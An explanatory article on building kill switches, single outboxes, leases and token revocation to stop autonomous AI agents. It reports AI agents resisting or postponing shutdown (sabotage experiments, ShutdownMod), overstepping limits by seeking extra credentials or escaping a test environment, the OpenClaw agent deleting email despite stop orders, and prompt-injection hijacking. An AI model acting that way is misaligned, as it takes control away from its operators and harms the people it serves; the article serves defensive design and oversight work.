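# Kill switches and single outboxes for autonomous AI agents

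## What a kill switch and a single outbox do

An AI agent is an AI model that works in a loop with tools and takes actions without a person choosing each step. A kill switch lets an operator halt its agents and take away their power to act. A single outbox is the one component through which those agents' messages can reach people. Both consist of ordinary software and procedures around the model, so an operator can install them without knowing why the model produces its outputs.

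### The agent and its parts

A shop that sells kitchen appliances by post might use an agent to handle its support email. The agent reads customers' messages, replies to them and updates their records.

A customer emails a shop to say that she has moved. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, passes her email to the model with the shop's standing instructions. The model returns a text request for her order history, and the harness runs the search and passes back the result. The model then outputs a request to change the address in her record and, after that, a request to send a reply. The model never touches the database or the mail server itself. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous systems, emphasizes that a model's output becomes an email only when the program that holds the account sends it. That program is conventional software,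 so conventional measures will stop it whatever the model produces.

The agent's tools are the search, the record editor and the mail function. To use them, the harness needs credentials, which are keys, passwords or tokens that let their holder use a service. The shop's agent has at least three, one each for the mailbox, the customer database and the company that supplies the model. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) counts every key, login and open session an agent can reach as part of its "blast radius", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

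When it is busy, the agent may also start sub-agents to handle parts of its task, such as refunds or late deliveries. Six cyber-security agencies from five countries warn, in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), that operators cannot always see these sub-agents or the chains of delegation behind them. An operator who stops only the original agent leaves most of the work running.

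The model is the easiest part of the agent to replace. In the newspaper article *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, compares the model to an actor and the harness to the stage. If one supplier cuts off its model, the harness can call another supplier's and continue the same task. Nguyen says a harness takes 20 to 30 lines of code. The shop's harness will be longer, but it can also keep the agent running after losing one model if it has another to call.

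### The global kill switch

A global kill switch is one control that halts all of an operator's agents and removes their power to act. Having one control means nobody has to search through several dashboards in an emergency. The switch also covers sub-agents and scheduled jobs that would start new agents. Removing the power to act is a separate step from halting, because a halted program can start again and a live credential works for any program that holds it.

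The help pages of Okta, an identity-management company, show the difference. Okta's kill switch is a manual procedure in which an administrator disables the agent's record, the application behind it and the server that issues its tokens. The agent then can't get new tokens, but the ones it already has keep working until they expire, unless the administrator also revokes them. If the shop's database tokens last an hour and the administrator doesn't revoke them, the agent can still access the customer records for up to an hour after the kill switch is used.

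The switch also has to sit outside the agent it stops. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025), which proposes a benchmark for such switches, takes its definition from industrial emergency stops, where the power to halt a process lies outside it. The NCSC likewise advised in August 2026 that stopping the agent's process may not be enough by itself.

Sellers use the term more loosely. JumpCloud's *What Is Kill-Switch Protocol?* applies it to a procedure for one agent or a whole class of agents. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes an "Agent Kill Switch" sold by the software company MuleSoft that can halt a request, a session, an agent or an entire company account. JetStream Security's "AI Kill Switch" shuts down a single agent and leaves the rest running, according to Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised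 AI agents* (2026). A stop that covers only one agent, session, tool or channel is a scoped stop. Scoped stops are usually the better choice, since the shop can pull its refund agent and still answer everyone else. But whoever uses one must already know which agent is at fault. The global switch is for when nobody knows yet, though it also stops every healthy agent.

Unlike a kill switch, typing "stop" into the agent's chat window only sends the model more text. The agent keeps its tools and credentials while the model decides how to respond. Perez reports that Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models and found that some sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, in up to 97% of runs for certain models, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. Most models were more likely to resist when that instruction was in the system prompt, which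 holds the operator's standing orders. A typed request can also let an outsider stop an agent that should keep running. In a case that Perez also cites, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

A filter on single actions can block an action but leaves the agent running. If the shop blocks any refund above £200, the £500 refund fails, but the agent can still try three refunds of £170. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) recommends being able to stop both individual actions and the agent's whole execution, and adds that the operator must track work the agent has delegated elsewhere. Perez observes that the standard preventive measures, narrow permissions and human approval before consequential steps, do not halt a system that is already running.

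### The single outbox

The single outbox is the only component that can send messages to people. Agents can submit drafts to it but do not control it. The design has no standard name in the industry, though its parts are familiar.

In the shop, this means taking the mailbox credential away from the agent's harness and giving it to a small separate program, the outbox. The agent's "send" tool becomes a "submit draft" tool. Each draft waits in a queue for a set hold time, during which software or a member of staff can check it. Then the outbox sends it or returns it. The outbox handles messages to anyone, by any medium, so if the agent can also text couriers or post replies on the shop's social media page, those messages go through the same queue.

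Giving the agent its own email account, even a single, clearly labelled one, does not create a single outbox. The agent holds the credentials, so it can send at any time and speed, and the shop learns what went out by reading the sent folder. Instructing the agent to write to customers only through the support queue is not enough either, because the agent can still use any other channel for which the harness has a working credential. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* quotes the NCSC's advice: "do not rely on prompting alone."

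The same advice suggests two kinds of proxy, or intermediary program. One adds a credential to an agent's request without showing it to the agent, and the other requires a person's approval for communications beyond agreed limits. A single program that did both and was the agent's only route to people would be close to an outbox. The six agencies also say that the designers or operators must decide when human approval is necessary. An outbox that lets the agent mark its own drafts "routine, no review" doesn't meet this condition, because it leaves that decision to the agent.

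### Why the two belong together

The kill switch limits how long harm continues, and the outbox limits what reaches people. Harm from a sent message is harder to undo because the shop generally can't delete the message once the customer's mail server has accepted it, and she may already have read it.

Some invented figures make the division clearer. Suppose the agent starts sending five wrong replies a minute, staff notice after 40 minutes, and the stop takes two minutes to complete. Without an outbox, 5 × 42 = 210 wrong replies reach customers. If an outbox holds each reply for 30 minutes and the stop freezes its queue, only the 60 replies from the first 12 minutes get out. With a 45-minute hold, none do. In general, for *r* bad messages a minute, *t* minutes from the first one to the completed stop and a hold time of *h* minutes, the number that reach people is *r* × (*t* − *h*), or zero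 when *h* exceeds *t*. This assumes that the outbox only delays messages and that no check catches any of them.

The stop has to cover the outbox as well as the agents. Otherwise the queue keeps running after the agents halt, and the remaining 150 replies go out on schedule. The hold time doesn't protect the customer records, because the agent has been editing those directly for 42 minutes. Only a faster stop would have reduced the damage there. An outbox alone therefore leaves the database exposed for as long as the trouble lasts, and a kill switch alone can't recall messages that have already been delivered.

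### Three ways the agent can go wrong

Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that in May 2026 the NCSC asked organisations to consider what would happen if an agent misunderstood its task, exceeded its scope or was manipulated by someone else. A kill switch and a single outbox perform differently in these cases.

**The mistaken agent** has misread something. The shop's returns policy allows 30 days for a refund and a year for a repair, but the agent confuses the two, promises refunds on year-old kettles and marks the records to match. It doesn't resist correction, so an ordinary scoped stop is enough, and often a corrected instruction is too. Its replies are polite, fluent and plausible, so a reviewer at the outbox will catch the error only if she knows the policy. The shop is more likely to discover it from its accounts. Using the switch then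 prevents further wrong promises, but customers have already received the earlier ones.

**The hijacked agent** follows an outsider's orders, usually because of prompt injection. The outsider hides instructions in material the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its operator had given them. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* describes the indirect form of this attack, in which an adversary supplies part of the content the model takes in. The shop's agent is vulnerable because its whole job is to read text from strangers, and it holds credentials they lack. The six agencies use the term "confused deputy" for the general pattern, in which someone with few rights manipulates an agent that has many.

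The outbox can catch an attempt to make the agent mail out the customer list, because the list has to pass through it and a message full of other people's addresses is easy to spot. It can't catch a quiet change to the bank details on a refund, because that change doesn't pass through it. The kill switch stops both attempts, but the poisoned email stays in the inbox, and an agent that restarts and reads it again may follow its instructions again. The agencies also warn that one compromised agent can mislead others, which is a reason to prefer the global switch over a scoped stop until staff know how far the trouble has spread.

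**The persistent agent** has the right task but goes past its limits to complete it. The agencies' example is an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that disables security updates to avoid reboots. In the shop, an agent told to clear the backlog by six looks for another credential when the refund tool rejects a request, and for another way to write to customers when the outbox holds its drafts. Something similar happened on a large scale in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face.

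How often agents resist shutdown in ordinary work is less clear. Perez cautions that the shutdown experiments use stylised dilemmas and that models often suspect a test. He cites a benchmark of realistic, benign scenarios in which resistance to shutdown appeared at a rate of about 16%, among the lowest of the misaligned motives it covered. That rate is well below the laboratory extremes but still far too high for an operator to ignore. The controls should also be designed with persistent agents in mind. A weak switch will usually stop an agent that is merely mistaken, but a persistent one may treat the switch and the outbox as obstacles to finishing its task, so neither control can depend on the agent's cooperation or be accessible with its credentials.

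### What neither control does

Neither control undoes what an agent has already done. An opinion article in Gulf News gives the example of an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the instruction, so somebody has to find out whether the payment is pending, has gone through or can still be cancelled. The shop's records likewise stay altered until they are restored by hand or from a backup.

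A kill switch also doesn't detect when it is needed. Okta's documentation says that policy violations and odd behaviour do not trigger its switch. As Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga says in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, "a brake doesn't tell you when to press it." Detection requires a separate system, which can miss many attacks. In one of Anthropic's tests, Axios reports, automated monitoring missed half of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight of them every time. An outbox gives a checker the chance to notice a bad message, but the checker can still miss it.

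The shop's switch stops only the shop's agents. Other companies' agents keep running, even if they use the same model, and a supplier that shuts down its own service does not stop copies that other people run on their own machines. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security compares a universal switch to shutting down the internet globally and advises companies to control their own agents. The switch may be unable to halt a copy of the shop's harness on a machine that nobody at the shop knew about, but revoking the credentials prevents that copy from opening the customer database or sending from the support address.

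## Building a stop that does not depend on the agent

### The OpenClaw inbox incident

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment work at Meta, typed repeated orders for her AI agent to stop deleting her email, but it continued. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on the user's own computer, in her case a Mac mini, and takes instructions through chat apps. Nearly all the evidence comes from posts and screenshots that Yue published on 23 February and that Willison (2026), a software developer, reproduced on his blog.

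Yue had told the agent to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved. The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her instruction was only text in the session's history, along with every email the agent had read since. When the history outgrows the amount of text a model can take in at once, the harness replaces the older part with a shorter version, a step known as compaction. Yue's real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and by her account the shorter version left out her instruction. Each later call to the model therefore included the clean-up job and the tools for doing it, but not the order to wait. Nothing else in the system enforced that order, and the mail tool ran delete commands whether or not she had approved them.

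A later message from the agent seems to contradict Yue, but it is weak evidence of what the model had in its input while it was deleting the emails. In The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, Yue asks whether the agent remembers being told to wait, and it replies that it does and that it violated the instruction. Her question restated the instruction, so the model could have produced that reply whether or not the original text had survived.

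At 6.00 pm Yue asked from her phone what the agent was doing, then sent "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" at one-minute intervals. The agent kept running commands. OpenClaw's harness can abort a run without going through the model, but only when a message exactly matches a phrase on its stop list. It treats any other message as conversation. In the release notes for a beta version numbered 24 February, OpenClaw (2026) added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the list, along with stop words in at least nine other languages. Judging by the timing, the harness probably didn't recognise either phrase when Yue sent it. The notes don't name "Stop don't do anything" among the additions, and a panicking user could still type something that isn't on the list.

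A message that the harness treats as conversation has to wait. OpenClaw's later documentation describes a "steer" setting, which passes the message to the model once the current tool calls finish, and "followup" and "collect" settings, which hold it until the run ends. Under "followup" or "collect", Yue's orders would have reached the model only after the deleting had ended. Under "steer", they would have arrived sooner, but only as more text for the model to respond to.

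The director finally ran to the Mac mini and killed all the processes on it, according to her message to the agent in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. That worked because an operating system can end a program without the program's cooperation. The model, wherever it ran, could have kept producing delete commands, but no harness was left to carry them out.

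Accounts of the damage differ. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an incident-monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, reports hundreds of deleted emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records an attempt to delete. The agent's message mentions bulk-trashing and archiving, and a user can often recover mail from the bin or the archive. Her remedy was only a partial stop, because the mailbox credential presumably still worked and the deletions could have resumed if the Mac mini had restarted OpenClaw automatically.

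### Verified stop requests

Yue's messages carried no proof of who had sent them. An agent that could check the sender might be more reliable, and Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues tested that idea in *ShutdownMod* (October 2026). They took recordings of agents working on software tasks, cut each one at a chosen point, inserted a request to stop and looked at what the model produced next. The model could stop, postpone, refuse or ask for a check of the digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The model's instructions identified the trusted operator's key, and a controller outside the model checked the signature and returned the result.

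The recordings came from SWE-bench Verified (repairing faults in real software projects), Terminal-Bench 2 (jobs done through typed commands) and SWE-chat (sessions between real developers and coding agents). The six requests included a plain "stop now", a notice that production systems were down, and a warning that the agent had nearly used up its budget. Testing seven models on 50 recordings from each source, with each request placed at ten positions, gave 63,000 trials. The table shows the percentage of requests that each model did not obey. Its last column comes from a smaller run of 300 trials per model, in which the request arrived as plain text with no signature to check.

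| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat | Terminal-Bench 2, no signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 47.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 29.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0 | 3.7 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0 | 23.0 |

Signatures help most models. With a signature available, four of the seven obeyed at least 98.9% of requests in every setting, but none obeyed every request. If an operator sends a stop request to 1,000 agents, a failure rate of 0.3% leaves about three running, and a rate of 11.7% leaves about 117.

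Agents sometimes failed to comply even after the sender was verified. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the controller had confirmed the signature. In one benchmark trial, Kimi verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it on the grounds that "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted".

A separate model categorized the reasons given for not complying. On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason was that the request looked suspicious, which accounted for 38.6% of non-compliant responses. Most of those responses came from Qwen, and few used the signature check. On SWE-chat, 25.8% put the task first, and another 18.5% agreed to stop but selected "postpone", which looks more like confusion than resistance. On SWE-bench, 14.4% claimed that the work was nearly finished, and 52.1% gave no reason. Some responses treated the budget warning as a deadline to work faster.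 Biyani and colleagues caution that these labels describe what the models wrote and don't establish their motivation.

Training a model to obey every stop request would make it easier for outsiders to switch off. When the researchers planted unsigned stop requests in files and query results that the agent read during its task, Gemini stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Grok in 15. Qwen, the worst at obeying genuine requests, stopped in none.

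In the experiment, the harness blocked the agents' task commands, and "stop" meant that the model selected the stop option, which doesn't show that a process ended and stayed ended. The study also didn't test whether agents would try to prevent a request from being sent. Its SWE-chat figures are probably the best guide to ordinary coding work, because two other models, asked how likely each transcript was to be a test, scored those sessions about the same as genuine ones (0.79 against 0.81) and the benchmark transcripts at about 0.95 or higher. Nobody yet has comparable figures for agents that answer customers or handle accounts.

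There is also a theoretical reason to expect some resistance. A stopped agent can't reach its goal, so an agent that picks actions by how well they serve its goal has a reason to avoid being stopped, even if it places no value on its own survival. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, shows when that reason disappears. In their model, a robot can take an action whose value to a human is *U*, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and let the human either permit it or switch the robot off. If the human permits exactly those actions with *U* > 0, proposing is worth E[max(*U*, 0)] on average, which is never less than the value of acting, E[*U*], or of switching off. If an action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10, acting is worth 2 on average and proposing is worth 6. The result assumes that the robot aims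 at what the human values, is unsure what that is, and expects the human to choose well. If the human chooses wrongly more than 40% of the time, acting becomes the better option, and a robot that is certain the action is good gains nothing by proposing it first. An operator can't confirm that a commercial model meets these conditions, so the stop shouldn't rely on them.

### The layers of a stop

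A typical installation has eight layers where an operator can cut without the agent's agreement, and each cut on its own leaves something running.

| If the operator cuts only this | This survives |
|---|---|
| Running processes | Programs on other machines, working credentials, and anything that will start the agent again |
| Access to the model | Tool calls already under way, scripts the agent has already started, and a harness that may switch to another model |
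| The tool gateway | The agent's loop, which keeps running and costing money, and any tool it can reach by another path |
| Credentials | Work on local files and public websites, and any session or token that a service still accepts |
| Network access | Everything the agent can do on its own machine, and work it has already handed to other systems |
| Scheduled jobs | The run now in progress |
| Sub-agents | The parent agent, which can start more |
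| Automatic restarts | The agent itself, until something else ends it |

Suppose staff at the kitchen-appliance shop kill the support agent's process and do nothing else. Many servers run a supervisor, a small program that restarts anything that crashes. It may treat the killed agent as crashed and restart it within seconds. Even if the supervisor is off, the scheduled job that checks the inbox every morning will start a new copy at six. A long command that the agent already sent to the database may also run to completion, because it runs on the database server rather than the agent's machine.

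Cutting off the model leaves a different gap, because scripts the agent has already started can run without it. An agent that needs to change thousands of records will often write a short script and run it, and that script will finish even if the model supplier closes the shop's account.

The tool gateway is the most useful single place to cut off agents, provided they can't bypass it. Akidau, Rockwood and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Out-of-Band Metadata for Safe Autonomous Agents*, describe such a design from their employer, Redpanda. Every tool request passes through one gateway and every call to a model through another. The agents log in under their own identities and never hold the model supplier's key, so they can't call the supplier directly. The gateways apply fixed rules that the agents can neither read nor change. A limit of ten trades an hour, for example, is a counter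 in the gateway, so it holds however the model interprets its instructions.

An operator could stop every agent in such a system by closing both the model gateway and the tool gateway. Redpanda's model gateway offers failover, which redirects calls to another model when one is unavailable. The stop has to apply before failover, or the gateway may treat it as an outage and redirect the calls. Closing the tool gateway alone can leave hundreds of agents retrying at the operator's expense, because a refused tool request comes back as an ordinary error and each agent's own software determines whether to retry. Akidau and colleagues support the design with a share-trading demonstration and report no attacks on it. They assume that the gateways are trustworthy and that administrators have set the rules correctly.

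A gateway can also help staff stop sub-agents. If each run has a number, and the gateway rejects any request without one, a sub-agent can't use a tool unless its request includes its parent's run number. Staff can then block that number to stop the parent and all its sub-agents, including any that nobody had listed.

A global stop should send all its orders at once where it can. Where it can't, this order is defensible, because each step stops the most harm still possible or protects a later step:

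1. Close the tool gateway and freeze the outbox. One change blocks most outside actions, including those of sub-agents that staff don't know about.
2. Block new starts by disabling the supervisor, the scheduled jobs and the creation of sub-agents. Otherwise the processes that staff kill later may return.
3. Close the model gateway, so that agents on machines that are slow to respond get no further instructions.
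4. End the processes, parents and sub-agents together, and cancel any commands still running on other servers.
5. Revoke the credentials. This can take a while when several outside services are involved, so the work should start immediately and nothing else should wait for it.
6. Cut the agents' machines off from the network, but keep open the paths that carry stop orders, confirmations and logs.

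Two situations change the order. If the agent runs on a personal computer with no gateway, as Yue's did, ending the process comes first. If an outsider may have copied a credential, revoking it comes first, because cutting off the agent won't affect the copy.

### Leases and failing closed

If the control service has crashed, or its link to the gateway is down, a stop order can't reach the gateway and the agents keep acting. With a lease, the agents can act only while permission keeps coming, so the same failures stop them.

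In the shop, the control service might renew the support agent's lease every 20 seconds, with each renewal lasting 60 seconds. The gateway checks the expiry time against its own clock for each request and refuses the request if the lease has expired. To stop the agent, staff end the renewals. A single lost renewal does not stop the agent. If the control service stops communicating, the gateway starts refusing requests 40 to 60 seconds later, depending on when the last renewal arrived. Shorter leases reduce that delay but make brief network faults more likely to stop the agent unintentionally. The explicit stop order is still useful because it can take effect before the lease expires.

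The gateway has to check the lease. If the harness checks its own lease, a broken or altered harness can keep acting after the lease expires. An expired lease blocks only new requests, so staff still have to cancel long-running commands that have already gone through.

Renewals should also depend on more than whether the program that sends them is still running. The shop could renew the lease only while logs are arriving, monitoring is working and someone is on duty. Turner reports that the NCSC suggested running early experiments in office hours, when more people can watch, and moving to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. Ending renewals at six o'clock would enforce the office-hours limit automatically. The NCSC also advises giving credentials the shortest workable lifetime. Their expiry acts as a slower lease at the services themselves and covers requests that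 don't pass through the gateway.

A gateway that fails closed refuses everything when it can't reach its control service. OpenClaw's release notes give a small example of the same principle. In its connection to one chat service, a setting meant to admit only approved senders could let messages from others through when the approved list was empty. The new version rejects everyone until the owner adds a name.

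Failing closed is more disruptive when it stops a whole business. A control service that works 99.9% of the time is down for nearly nine hours a year, during which even healthy agents sit idle and customers wait. A faulty update to the control service, or an attack on it, can halt the entire operation. After a few false stops, staff may ask for a bypass, which is probably the greatest long-term danger to the control.

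Failing open avoids those problems but lets agents work when nobody can stop them. The risk is greater because the same intruder or network failure may cause both an outage and an emergency. A partial shutdown is a middle option. During an outage, the shop could let the agent search orders and prepare drafts while the gateway blocks edits and refunds.

Running several copies of the control service reduces false stops. But if any copy can renew a lease, a stop has to reach all of them, because one copy that missed the order would keep the agents running. Some jobs also can't safely stop without warning. For example, an agent that directs emergency calls needs a person or a simple automatic system ready to take over before its operator lets the gateway fail closed.

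### Immediate cuts and controlled halts

Designers of industrial machinery also have to choose between stopping at once and stopping under control. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops by what happens to the power. A category 0 stop removes power from the moving parts immediately. A category 1 stop keeps the power on until the machine has come to rest under control, then removes it. A category 2 stop is also controlled but leaves the power on. ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, permits only categories 0 and 1. It also requires that resetting the emergency stop not restart the machine, and that restarting take a separate, deliberate action.

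An agent's equivalent of electrical power is its access to tools, credentials and the model. Pausing its loop while leaving that access in place resembles a category 2 stop. This isn't a kill switch, but it can be enough when staff want to correct an agent that has misread a returns policy.

The choice between category 0 and category 1 depends largely on what the agent is doing when it is stopped. Suppose it has converted 3,000 of the shop's 8,000 customer records to a new address format when someone presses the switch. An immediate cut is safe if the agent is making all 8,000 changes in one transaction, which the database applies completely or not at all. The database discards the unfinished transaction, and every record keeps its old format. If the agent is saving each record separately, the cut leaves 3,000 addresses in the new format and 5,000 in the old one, and the program that prints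 courier labels may misread some of them.

Refunds are harder because they involve two companies. The agent tells the payment company to send £40 and then marks the order as refunded. No transaction in the shop's database can also cover the payment company's system, so if the agent is stopped between the two steps, the order still looks unrefunded and an employee may pay the customer again.

In a controlled halt, the gateway immediately refuses all new requests from the agent. Clean-up code that the shop's engineers wrote in advance then has a fixed time, perhaps ten seconds, to reverse the unfinished change or record where it stopped. When the time is up, the remaining cuts go ahead whether or not the clean-up has finished. The clean-up code uses its own credential, which the agent never holds. The model has no part in the process, so the agent can't ask for more time. Several models in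 ShutdownMod gave as their reason for not stopping that their work was nearly finished, and an agent that could extend its own halt might do so for the same reason.

Reversing a half-finished change is usually safer than completing it, because the change itself may be harmful. If a hijacked agent is stopped partway through replacing a customer's bank details, clean-up code that finishes the replacement would complete the fraud.

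The immediate cut is the better default when an outsider may be directing the agent or when staff don't know what has gone wrong. A controlled halt is better when the fault is known and leaving a change half done would cause serious problems. Engineers can make the choice easier in advance by putting related changes in one transaction and logging each intended payment before sending it. Staff can then use the log to work out what happened, even after an immediate cut.

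### The NCSC's advice and commercial switches

According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC issued its advice on stopping agents in a blog post on 20 August 2026, as an interim measure until formal guidance replaces it. The post followed a government-backed safety assessment in July. CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard* reports that researchers in that assessment found 19 instances, across ten evaluation runs, of agents taking autonomous actions that involved real people or organisations. The most serious was a failed attack on an open-source software project.

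The NCSC advised that operators should always be able to "pull the plug". According to Turner's account, this may require controls that quickly restrict the network and break the link between the agents and the model. These measures directly address three of the eight layers, namely processes, network and model, and the advice on short-lived credentials helps with a fourth. Infosecurity Magazine also reports a recommendation to keep the agents, their supporting systems and the model service separate where possible, which makes it easier to cut one off and leave the logs running. At the top level of the NCSC's scale for network restrictions, the agent has no outside connection and the model runs on the operator's own machines. No supplier can cut off the model at that level, so the operator's model server needs a switch.

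CrowdStrike, a US cybersecurity company, launched its AI Kill Switch on 3 November 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents*. CrowdStrike claims that an administrator can use it to stop a running agent, keep it from relaunching on chosen machines and cut off its access to the company network. As described, the tool goes further than the NCSC's advice in one respect, because it also blocks restarts.

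CrowdStrike described the product as available immediately, but it could not yet end an agent's process on the machine where it runs, as Yue did by hand in February. The announcement places termination "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint", the endpoint being that machine, and DQ Channels also lists endpoint termination as planned. A stop at the gateway blocks the agent's traffic, but the process may well keep running and working on local files. In September SiliconANGLE reported that CrowdStrike's AI Gateway was in pre-beta, with general release due the following quarter. A buyer should therefore ask whether the gateway is in general release and which agents send their traffic through it.

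Other vendors sell stops that act on different layers. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* describes a product from Straiker that can suspend an agent or revoke its access to tools and data, and one from Trust3 AI that can trigger automatically when an agent's security score falls below a set level.

Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform, launched on 28 September 2026, has two parts. OpenShell runs each agent in an isolated workspace, where it can use only the files, tools, networks and credentials that the operator's rules permit. Sentry monitors the agent from a BlueField-4, a processor separate from the one running the agent. This separation is an advantage if the agent or an intruder has taken over the main machine. Business Today's *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to keep AI agents within boundaries* reports that Sentry can inspect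 an agent's requests and the responses to them. Nvidia claims that Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds of an attempt to cross its boundary.

OpenShell was already available to download. The platform as a whole is a reference design that other companies can turn into products, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia’s new platform looks to stop AI agents breaking out of control*. An operator who wants Sentry also needs the hardware it runs on. Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* calls it a safety net rather than a universal off switch.

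The quarantine Nvidia describes also responds to a broken rule, while a global kill switch responds to a person's order. An agent that does damage with tools it has permission to use may never set off the quarantine. OpenClaw had permission to manage Yue's mail, so a watchdog of this kind would have stopped the deletions only if she had written a rule against deleting in bulk without approval. Republic World's *OpenShell And Sentry Watchdog* points out that Nvidia leaves such rules to the organisations that run the agents.

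## Measuring and testing how fast the stop works

### Counting the actions before a stop

When an agent goes wrong, it keeps acting while staff notice the problem, while they decide what to do, and for some time after they give the order to stop. That last period is the stop latency. The total exposure is:

actions before the stop = rate × (time to detect + time to decide + stop latency) + actions already in progress

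In this formula, latency ends when the agent can no longer start anything new. The last term covers actions the agent has already started that nobody can call back.

Suppose the kitchen-appliance shop's agent sends 20 wrong emails a minute directly from its mail account, with no outbox to delay them. Staff take 10 minutes to notice and 5 to decide. If the mail service checks with the shop before every send, the stop is practically instant and 20 × 15 = 300 wrong emails go out. If the service accepts a token that lasts 60 minutes, and the agent obtained a fresh one just before the stop order, the total is 20 × 75 = 1,500. With a five-minute token it is 20 × 20 = 400. The two token totals are worst cases. A token will typically be about halfway through its life when the order comes, which gives 900 and 350.

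Replacing the 60-minute token with a check before every send prevents up to 1,200 emails. After that, the stop can only get faster if people respond faster. Replacing a five-minute token with an instant stop prevents at most 100 emails, as does noticing the problem five minutes sooner.

The last term is easy to overlook. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six open-source frameworks that developers use to build harnesses. Each test program started a tool, cancelled the run and recorded whether the tool still took effect after the framework had reported the cancellation. This happened in at least one setup for every framework. Typically the tool ran on a separate thread, a line of work inside the program that the framework couldn't interrupt, so cancelling the run only made the harness stop waiting for the tool. Khan has an interest in the result, as the distributor of a product that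 fixes the problem, but the tests involve no AI model and are easy to repeat.

He puts the damage at one action per cancelled tool, but a single action may be small or very large. If the shop's mail tool accepts a list of recipients, one request can reach all 8,000 customers and outweigh everything else in the formula. Staff should know the largest single action that each tool allows.

### Why a revoked token keeps working

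Many services accept a token without checking with its issuer that it is still valid. The token contains the holder's identity, its permissions and an expiry time, followed by the issuer's digital signature. The service verifies the signature with a public key it already has and compares the expiry time with its own clock. This is fast and works even when the issuer is offline. But when staff revoke the token, only the issuer's records change, so the service keeps accepting it until it expires. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation*, a help page for the software-development service Azure DevOps, warns that access can continue for up to an hour after an administrator deletes an account.

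The simplest remedy is for the service to check every request with the issuer. This delays each request and makes the service depend on the issuer, but at 20 emails a minute the delay hardly matters. Khan's product, a program that allows or blocks each action, added about a millisecond per write in his tests, though a query to a distant issuer would take longer. The shop can't make an outside mail company do this check, but it can put the check in its own gateway and keep the mail company's token there.

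With continuous access evaluation, the issuer notifies the service when something important changes. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) describes how Microsoft's login system and the services that rely on it exchange these events directly, so a service can refuse a token before it expires. Microsoft made this generally available in January 2022. Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025), in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, define standard events, including revoked sessions and changed or revoked credentials. The standard applies to "human or robotic users", so it can cover agents. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) specifies the minimum features products need to work together.

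The standard defines the events, but the speed and coverage depend on the product. Microsoft's general guide, also titled *Continuous access evaluation*, describes the goal as a near-immediate response but warns of delays of up to 15 minutes while an event spreads. In the shop's example, a 15-minute delay means 20 × 30 = 600 wrong emails, which is worse than using a plain five-minute token with no events. Coverage is narrower for software than for people. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, accounts that belong to programs get this protection only for requests to Microsoft Graph, the company's main interface to its cloud data. Managed identities, which are accounts whose credentials Microsoft manages, don't get it.

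Tokens under continuous evaluation can also last longer, up to 28 hours instead of the normal 60 to 90 minutes, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026). Microsoft reasons that expiry matters less because events now end access. But if the event never reaches the service, access ends only when the token expires, and a fresh 28-hour token would let the shop's agent send 20 × (15 + 1,680) = 33,900 emails.

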